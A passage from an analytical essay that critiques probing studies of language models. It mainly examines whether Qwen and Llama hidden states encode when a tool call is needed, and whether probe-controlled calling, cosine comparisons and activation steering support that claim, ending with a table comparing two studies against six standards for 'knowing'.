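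The same study lets us calculate how much of the result is forced. As a possible remedy, Cheng and colleagues used the probe to control the model, requiring a tool call when the probe predicted that one was needed and blocking it otherwise. The model's decision then always matches the probe's prediction, so the remaining mismatch is the probe's error rate on the test cases. In this table, the figures for never calling a tool come from all the cases, and the others come from the held-out 30%.

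| Model and task | Mismatch before | Mismatch with the probe in control | Mismatch if it never called | Errors that must fall on execution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B, arithmetic | 41.58% | 9.42% | 14.5% | at least 77% |
| Qwen3 8B, factual questions | 30.49% | 19.92% | 26.3% | at least 35% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, arithmetic | 37.83% | 14.75% | 40.6% | at least 61% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, factual questions | 28.66% | 15.85% | 27.9% | at least 45% |

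If the researchers used the same probe for both analyses, the last column equals the relative reduction in mismatches, (before − after) / before, that the paper reports as the benefit of the remedy.

For the factual questions, the test figures do not imply that most errors are execution errors. However, the paper reports the probes' scores and the remedy's results on held-out cases but does not mention limiting the tracing to those cases. If the tracing also included the training cases, the probe would look more accurate than it is. A probe with thousands of weights can fit about 570 training questions almost perfectly, so its error rate over all 817 questions might be about 6% for Qwen3 8B. At least 81% of the errors would then have to be execution errors.

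Cheng and colleagues also report that many mismatches occur when the probe is very confident, and infer that uncertain cognition does not cause them. But this confidence is the probe's output, which can be high because a problem is long, whether or not the model has any estimate of its own chances of success.

### What the directions and the correction show

Cheng and colleagues also trained a second probe to predict the tool call itself, and measured the cosine between the two probes' weights. The weights were partly aligned in some middle layers, but the cosine was close to zero at the last token in the late layers, from which the model computes its next token. In Llama 3.1 70B, the final-layer values were −0.018 for arithmetic and 0.026 for factual questions. Cheng and colleagues take this lack of alignment as the reason knowledge does not become action.

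A cosine near zero is weak evidence for that explanation. Two random directions in a space of several thousand dimensions usually have a cosine within about 0.03 of zero. Need and calls were also almost uncorrelated in the models' behaviour, with correlations between −0.07 and 0.22 in arithmetic. Probes trained on two almost unrelated labels should have almost unrelated weights, so the cosine may only reflect the mismatch between need and calls.

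Two probes with orthogonal weights can also make identical predictions. Suppose two numbers in the hidden state are always equal, so h = (s, s). A need probe with weights (1, 0) and an action probe with weights (0, 1) are orthogonal, but both compute s. Correlating the two probes' outputs over many questions would avoid this problem.

The correction is better evidence that the hidden states contain something useful. For Llama 3.1 8B in arithmetic, the probe cut the mismatch to 14.75%, while neither always calling a tool nor never calling one would get it much below 40%. For Qwen3 8B, the mismatch fell from 41.58% to 9.42%, but never calling a tool would achieve most of that reduction. The paper measures how often the calls match the need label and does not report whether the final answers became more accurate.

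A signal can be useful without being a belief, however. An engineer could use a probe to decide when to call a calculator even if the probe only detects long expressions. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the need for a tool is easier to decode in arithmetic because a problem's form shows how difficult it is. Their 13 families of problems range from 21 + 59 to 867 × 671, and they report no text-only classifier for comparison.

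They tested whether the action direction controls the calls by steering along it, which corrected 94.5% to 100% of the wrong decisions in arithmetic and 66.2% to 99.1% on the factual questions. They did not steer along the need direction, because they see no output that would faithfully show the model's internal cognition. They describe the cognition probe's result as correlational. But the model's tool calls are an output that would show this. If pushing the hidden state towards "needed" changed how often the model called a tool, and a random push of equal size did not, that would be evidence that the model uses the signal.

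Another possible output is the model's answer when asked whether it needs a tool. In arithmetic, these answers correlated weakly with actual need, as the earlier table shows. On the factual questions, the correlation was between −0.04 and 0.19 for three models, and Llama 3.1 8B answered "no" to every question. The models may encode a need that they cannot report, or the probe may have learned something from the labels that the models do not use. The published experiments do not distinguish these explanations.

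### Both cases under each standard

The table applies the six standards for knowing to both studies. "Not tested" means that the study reports no experiment that would show whether the standard is met, even if it collected some of the necessary data.

| Standard | Hazards in patient messages | Need for a tool |
|---|---|---|
| Decodable by some probe | Met. AUROC 0.98 at layer 23 and 0.96 at layer 0. | Met in arithmetic, and less clearly for factual questions. |
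| Decodable by a simple probe under controls | Not tested. The probe is linear, but there is no text-only, random-label, untrained-model or within-source comparison. | Not tested. The probe is linear, but there is no text-only, random-label or untrained-model comparison. |
| Readable through the output scores | Not tested. The study compares the scores of words such as "emergency" only between detected and missed hazards. | Not tested. The study records the probability of a call but not how well it ranks questions by need. |
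| Causally used in some behaviour | Not tested for the probe's direction. Steering along a related direction corrected at most 19 of 79 misses. | Not tested for the need direction. Steering along the action direction changed most calls. |
| Available for report and for many tasks | Not tested. | Mostly not met for report. Stated need correlates with actual need at −0.04 to 0.23. Other tasks not tested. |
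| A stable disposition to act on it | Not met. Qwen flagged 45.1% of hazards, or 72.9% on the refined reading. | Not met. Mismatches occur in 26.5% to 54.0% of arithmetic problems and 30.8% to 41.8% of factual questions. |
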